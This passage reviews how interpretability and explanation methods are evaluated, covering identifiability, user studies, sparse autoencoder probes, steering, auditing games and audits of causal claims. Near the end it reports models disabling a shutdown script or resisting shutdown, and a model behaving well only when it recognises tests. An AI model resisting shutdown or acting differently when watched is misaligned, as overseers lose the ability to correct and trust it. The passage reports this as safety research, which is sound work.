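The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest error L, apart from differences agreed to be irrelevant. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the queries are interchange interventions and the explanations are alignments. If even the lowest error is high, no admissible explanation describes the network well, which is a separate problem from identifiability.

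Identifiability can fail because there is too little evidence, which the paper calls underspecification. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for speech, with value z₁, and another for music, with value z₂. A second autoencoder could store z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, and its decoder could undo the mixing and rebuild the activations just as accurately. A sparsity penalty narrows the choice but, as with the "red bird" latent, may favour the wrong dictionary. Joshi and colleagues argue that separating two concepts requires data in which they vary independently. If sentiment and topic always change together, a method can recover only the combination. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

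Identifiability can also fail because the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper calls this overdetermination, and the backup heads that took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers are a likely example. More data of the same kind won't single out one explanation, because each candidate describes a mechanism that exists in the network.

The paper works through the smallest possible case. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units copy it, so that A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = "A or B". The admissible explanations are the four circuits that contain A, B, both or neither, with any excluded unit fixed at 0. Suppose that X is 0, and compare what happens when someone sets A or B to 1:

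| | Output without intervention | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only query is the ordinary output, three circuits have zero error, so the task is not identifiable. When the two interventions are added as queries, only the circuit with both units has zero error.

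Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. This preference is a legitimate way to narrow ℰ, and it helps when the evidence is thin. In this example, though, it rules out the only full description, the circuit with both units, and can't choose between the other two circuits. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two units alike must rank their circuits equally. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

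Richer interventions work better here. When at least one explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. However, we knew both routes in advance, and in a large network a backup route may become active only in some contexts. Incompatible explanations can also all pass the interchange tests if ℰ is flexible enough, as the results on alignment maps show.

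A less strict response is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, by Lagrange and by Hamilton, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that others exist. Joshi and colleagues accept that different purposes need different degrees of certainty. Steering a model may require only the group of dimensions that contains a concept, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. But they object that success on one set of tests doesn't show which of the surviving explanations will hold elsewhere. In the small network, an engineer who trusted the circuit with only A would predict every ordinary output correctly. But if the engineer then disabled A to stop the behaviour,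 the output would still equal X because of B.

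## Tests with people and practical tasks

Even if several explanations fit a network equally well, one may still help people use the network. Researchers test this by checking whether explanations help people judge a model, or by using an explanation method for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and comparing it with simpler tools. These tests can be run without knowing how the network actually produced its output, but for that reason they can't show that an explanation is faithful.

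### Choosing between explanations that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all accepted that the scores would differ, since each method has its own scale. They worried when two methods gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs, for example when only one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for denying a loan.

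The researchers used these complaints to define measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one method's top three features, in order, are age, income and debt, and another's are age, debt and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

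"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on tables, news sentences and photographs. For the top 11 words in the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored larger patches, had a correlation of 0.90. Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, but that comparison used the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three.

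On COMPAS, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected because the first pair measures the effect of a small change and the second measures a contribution relative to a baseline. Both can be correct and still rank the features differently, as with the linear model used earlier for deletion scores, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is unfaithful. But users need to know what each method measures.

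Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and that the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

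Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of the 14. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the answers are consistent with the lack of any agreed procedure.

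### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new images, including its mistakes. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. They did this three times, with different images each time. Most groups saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a map might give away the answer. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked visually striking areas and were made without using the classifier.

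The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last test.

| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Striking areas only | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
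| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output, helped people significantly. In the second, the classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves, a task untrained people find very hard. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, so people learned something about the classifier's strategy that they hadn't worked out from the images alone. In the third, an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped.

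These results are good evidence that attribution maps can be useful, and that the best method depends on the task. They are more encouraging than the user studies by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who had not been warned about a spurious cue rarely rejected the network. But it is easier to notice a snowy background and predict accordingly than to decide whether an unfamiliar model is safe to recommend.

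Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were not generally more useful, and some of those with the best scores helped people least. This is a good reason not to choose a method for users by its deletion score. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

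Their explanation for the foxes is that a map shows which parts of an image the classifier used but not what it detected there. If a classifier separates two foxes by the shape of their ears, a faithful map highlights the ears in both cases, and the viewer still doesn't know which shape indicates which fox. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This remains a hypothesis because they tested only three tasks, but it shows how a faithful explanation could be useless to its reader.

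### Catching the model's mistakes

People who make decisions with a model's help also need to know when to overrule it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four, and three of these groups also saw an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for every option. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

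Students who read an explanation written by a language model recovered from the AI's errors in 13 of 80 opportunities (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for students who saw probabilities. But the difference across the four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, so DCNet's errors may have been easier to notice.

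The students with explanations accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% against 75.8%. Their overall accuracy was about 57% (0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2), close to the 60.5% of the students with probabilities. Students who worked alone got 24.6% right, and none of the additions was significantly better than the AI's answer by itself.

An experiment with 27 other students measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw a heatmap or a written explanation, and could change their choice each time. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

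The result reversed when 80 students answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right 60% of the time.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Accepted when right (%) | Recovered when wrong (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
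| The language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

The paper gives the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one may be a misprint, but the language model's explanations had a large lead in accuracy. They helped students do better than the AI. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less informative here, because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The tasks, models and explanations all differed between the experiments, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

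These explanations did not have to be faithful to be useful. The experts wrote about the logic questions, not about how ChatGPT-5 answered them, yet students who read the explanations recovered from somewhat more errors than students who saw only the answer. Readers can check an argument against the question wherever the argument came from, so a language model's explanation could help even if it didn't describe how the model reached its answer.

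In a user study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people noticed fewer errors in a chain of reasoning when its tone was confident, although their stated trust hardly changed. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Neither average confidence (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively) nor people's own ratings of how much they relied on the AI differed significantly. These ratings alone can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

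### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They used sparse probing, usually with 16 or 128 latents instead of one. For comparison, they trained five kinds of probe, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations.

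With so many methods, some SAE probe would win on some tasks by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When SAE probes were included, the researchers chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly as a result.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, but found no consistent advantage with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5). When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was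 too broad.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on a weak baseline.

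Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025, and their team then gave SAE research a lower priority. They used probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they tested the probes on new datasets that included new jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the text's key words.

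A linear probe scored 0.999 on this test. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The original SAE's reconstruction of the activations lacked some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on it scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the activations themselves.

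Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns. They offer several possible reasons, including that the SAEs missed the right concepts or that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of concepts. The result shows that these SAEs worked poorly for this task, but it does not show that their latents were meaningless.

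### Steering a model

Researchers also use internal directions to steer a model, for example to make it mention baseball in every answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for steering and for detecting concepts in two Gemma models in *AxBench* (2025). For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of SAE latents and had a language model write example texts for each concept.

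The simplest internal method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction w to the activations steers the model:

h′ = h + αw

A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f). An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't succeed by producing incoherent text that mentions the concept.

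| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. Even word counts detected concepts far better than the latent with the matching label, though vocabulary alone was enough for most of the detection test. Using labelled examples to choose latents greatly improved detection but not steering, so bad labels explain much of the latents' poor detection result. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that a direction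 can reveal a concept without controlling it.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replies that SAEs need better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Among the latents likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches in each subject area. In several areas, steering with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

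This comparison somewhat favors the SAEs. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, and prompting also did better with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. The ratings of whether the concept was present are better evidence. On those ratings alone, the gap between latents and prompting almost disappeared, which suggests that the new labels described the latents' effects well. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some latents steer as their labels predict. AxBench tested whether SAEs could supply a useful latent for a concept chosen beforehand, which is closer to what someone who wants to control a model needs.

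### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these comparisons start with a known concept, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are more valuable for finding concepts that aren't known in advance, such as when auditors look for what makes a model biased, or health researchers look for what predicts an illness.

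In Google DeepMind's project, for example, Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated harmless from harmful requests and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They doubt they would have noticed this using only linear probes. They removed such formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the linear probe outperformed the SAE. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on data with a similar flaw, and those probes failed on new datasets.

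Kantamneni and colleagues found two more flawed datasets. The first was meant to separate human from AI writing. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation led them to discover that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. The second was a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, in which a latent responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences from this set, and their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

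The latent was much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about as accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the others. The researchers also found that they could have detected both flaws without the SAE, by looking at the words or sentences to which logistic regression responded. But they ran these checks after they had found the flaws with the SAE, and someone starting with logistic regression might have missed them.

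Auditing games are a fairer test of discovery. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then measure how often an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can identify it with and without a given tool. *AuditBench* (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. On one group of models, tools that inspect activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best tools overall relied only on questioning the models and studying their answers, in a more structured way than the agent did by default.

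A tool that inspects activations may also seem to help only because the auditor asked the model too few questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving every method the same questions and answers. Its test models had learned to follow a decision tree, and their own explanations were faithful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every method that looked inside it. Internal methods are least needed here, since the model already gives its reasons.

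*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from auditing games can vary considerably with how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model. It is also unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will find those that arise naturally.

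## Audits of published claims, and the remedies proposed

Few papers on explanation methods report tests with people like those by Colin, Cohen and their colleagues, but how few is hard to say. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A narrower search for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" left 253. The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested explanations on people. That is 0.7% of the 18,254. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.)

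The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The narrower search matched "user" or "human" only when one of seven terms, such as "test", "feedback" or "interview", followed closely. It could easily miss a paper whose abstract reports "a user study with 200 participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five tested with users, nearly 30 times their own rate. The samples differ, however, and some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and make no claim about users.

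The results for the 237 papers they read are more reliable. Of these papers, 109 (46%) mentioned human testing or feedback but did not test the explanations on people. Some had only compared them with human-labelled data. Among the 128 that ran a test, 13 did not report the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether people found the method explainable, which measures plausibility.

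### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Two other audits examined claims about what happens inside networks. Joshi and colleagues compared such claims with their evidence, using three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. They illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses some requests:

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
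|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

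Suppose half of all prompts leave a certain trace in a layer, and the model refuses 90% of the prompts with the trace and 10% of the others. The trace predicts refusal well, since P(refusal | trace) is 0.9 while P(refusal) is 0.5. But if an earlier layer causes both the trace and the refusal, and no later layer uses the trace, inserting it does not change the refusal rate. In Pearl's notation, P(refusal | do(trace)) is still 0.5, where "do" means that someone set the value.

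For the audit, Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, extracted 186 claims and gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording. Among methods, probing counted as association, the first level, and ablation and activation patching counted as intervention, the second. In the wording, "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as the third level. A paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a property therefore makes a claim two levels above its evidence. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) went beyond their evidence, 76 by one level and 23 by two.

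Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, which fell short of the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Even high agreement would not have proved the ratings right, since the models learned from overlapping texts.

The result also depends on how raters read ordinary phrases, since "the circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. It was 41.9% in the automated run, which used Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt. The raters also treated "may encode" as "encodes". As the researchers acknowledge, the audit therefore measures how a hasty reader could take a claim, not what its authors meant or whether the finding is true. For example,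 one paper with inflated wording reported results that several groups had replicated.

The third level also combines counterfactuals about a single prompt with claims that a mechanism is unique, which are much harder to establish. The counterfactuals can be easy to check, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

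Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim. For example, someone who patches activations to find a mechanism assumes that the patch does not open a route the network normally leaves unused. That assumption fails in the small network by Makelov and colleagues, where patching the diagonal direction opened such a route.

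Lin and Liu chose ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five papers presented a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section, but the larger sample adds little because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly show whether a paper has one. The coders agreed on whether assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

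A paper can also test an assumption without listing it. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that their indirect-object circuit includes every relevant pathway. But Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with their completeness criterion and reported that the circuit did not fully meet it. A list of assumptions would have made this test easier to find, but would not have added a new one.

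### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the sample, random seed or settings, or arises because researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. The circuits that changed when Méloux and colleagues resampled their sentences are an example.
- **Poor fit:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly.
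- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did for the tiny XOR networks.
- **Mismatch:** the researchers measured something other than what they claim. They might show that a probe can read a verb's tense, for instance, and conclude that the network uses it.

XOR also provides a simple case of poor fit. If an explanation treats the output as a sum of separate contributions from each input, a(x₁) + b(x₂), then the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because both sums contain the same four terms. For XOR, the sums are 0 and 2, so no explanation of this form can be right, however much data is available.

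More data helps with the first error but not with the other three. One experiment can contain several errors. Researchers who run many uncorrected tests on a random version of BERT and find activations that correlate with sentiment have made an estimation error. If they then say that the network computes sentiment, they add a mismatch.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using interpretable models instead of black boxes for such decisions, which would avoid most of these problems. An interpretable model has a form people can read, such as a short list of rules, so the model is its own explanation. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, we could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the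 time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when.

An explanation can imitate a model's outputs without using the same inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

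Complex models also leave more room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

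Researchers still disagree about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate than black boxes. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as disputed.

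The best objection to Rudin's advice is that it applies to too few problems. Photographs and texts don't come as tables with meaningful columns, and nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do what current language models do. Rudin believes that image classifiers can have some forms of interpretability built in without losing accuracy, but her argument is much stronger for bail and lending than for chatbots. Companies also profit from keeping their models secret, and Rudin thinks only policy can remove that obstacle.

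Calling a model readable also implies that people can understand it, which needs testing. Suh and colleagues gave no credit to papers that skipped such tests on the grounds that their models were explainable by design. They cite a study in which experts were far too confident that they understood methods they had helped to create.

### Stating assumptions and choosing words

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. In the main text, they want authors to number the assumptions, test or stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They model this on econometrics, where researchers still argue about causal claims but expect each other to state what the claims depend on.

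Joshi and colleagues recommend matching verbs to evidence. They praise a paper by Chaudhary and Geiger for saying that features "mediate knowledge", because it tested those features by intervening on them. If a study has only trained a probe, "can be read from" is safer than "encodes". Changing the verb takes almost no effort, but it only makes the claim fit the evidence and doesn't change how reliable the finding is.

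The main danger of a required section is that authors will fill it with boilerplate. Lin and Liu foresee this and ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty checklists. Even a sincere author may be unable to test the most important assumption. Wang and colleagues, for example, could test only a few of the many subsets of their circuit, and they didn't know beforehand which ones would reveal a missing pathway. But the section still helps readers if it tells them that a conclusion depends on an untested assumption.

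### Random baselines and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug in a clinical trial. It recommends that researchers report how well the best explanation fits, how much it varies, and which other explanations fit equally well. It also recommends running the same analysis on altered versions of the network, such as one with all its weights or only one block randomised, one with its activations rotated at random, or a partly trained copy. These baselines answer different questions; a partly trained copy, for example, can show whether a finding appears before the network has learned the task. If the method works on a finished network, none of this requires retraining, and some of the comparisons need only a single run.

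The paper itself makes the best objection, that beating a random network is "a low bar". Two incompatible circuits from a trained network can both pass this test easily. Reporting every explanation that fits would be more honest than reporting one, but nobody can list them all for a large network.

A comparison with a baseline is also only as reliable as the measure used to make it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by known amounts and tested whether six quality measures detected the damage. Infidelity, which tests whether the output responds to altered inputs as the explanation predicts, failed to penalise explanations with shuffled values. Complexity and sparseness, which favour explanations that concentrate on few features, rated the damaged explanations above the intact ones. Comparing a trained network with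 a random one by such a measure could give a precise result that does not reflect the quality of the explanations. Researchers can use deliberate damage to check a measure before they rely on it.

### Judging methods by concrete results

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that carry out long tasks. The team now chooses a goal that matters for safety and a task that measures progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and uses complex ones only when those fail.

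While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. The chain of thought might have been unfaithful, but the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt. However, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

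Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about a wider goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. Their example is the sparse autoencoder probes that did worse on new data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that practical benchmarks, like any other measurement, need random baselines and uncertainty estimates.

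The DeepMind team's favourite success shows that a practical result can depend on a faithful explanation. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team acknowledges, though it thinks this unlikely, that the direction may have included concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The 8% rate is consistent with both readings, so deciding between them requires a faithful account of what the direction does.

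Leo Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) defends the older goal of full understanding. Gao compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to changing software settings until a program runs again, because nobody knows when either will fail. Knowing why a fix works should make it more likely to carry over to future models, or at least give some warning before it breaks. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the indirect-object circuit, for a task of similar difficulty, has 26 heads with 64 channels each. However, the smaller circuits come from networks that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, which is closer to Rudin's remedy than to explaining an existing model. Gao also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

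A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because it would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the explanation. Heads that compensate for one another make this hard in practice as well as in theory. The commenter sees little difference between the pragmatic approach and one that aims only for more robust answers to particular questions.

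In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh raises the opposite worry, that researchers will pursue task scores at the expense of understanding. Studying a network's internals takes extra resources and must still compete with simpler methods that don't use them, so researchers may abandon a discovery that improves no score. The DeepMind team's rules leave some room for such discoveries, because they allow a period of open exploration, and the task that follows can be as modest as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A correct prediction is useful to an engineer, and it is also evidence for the explanation behind it if other explanations would have predicted something different.
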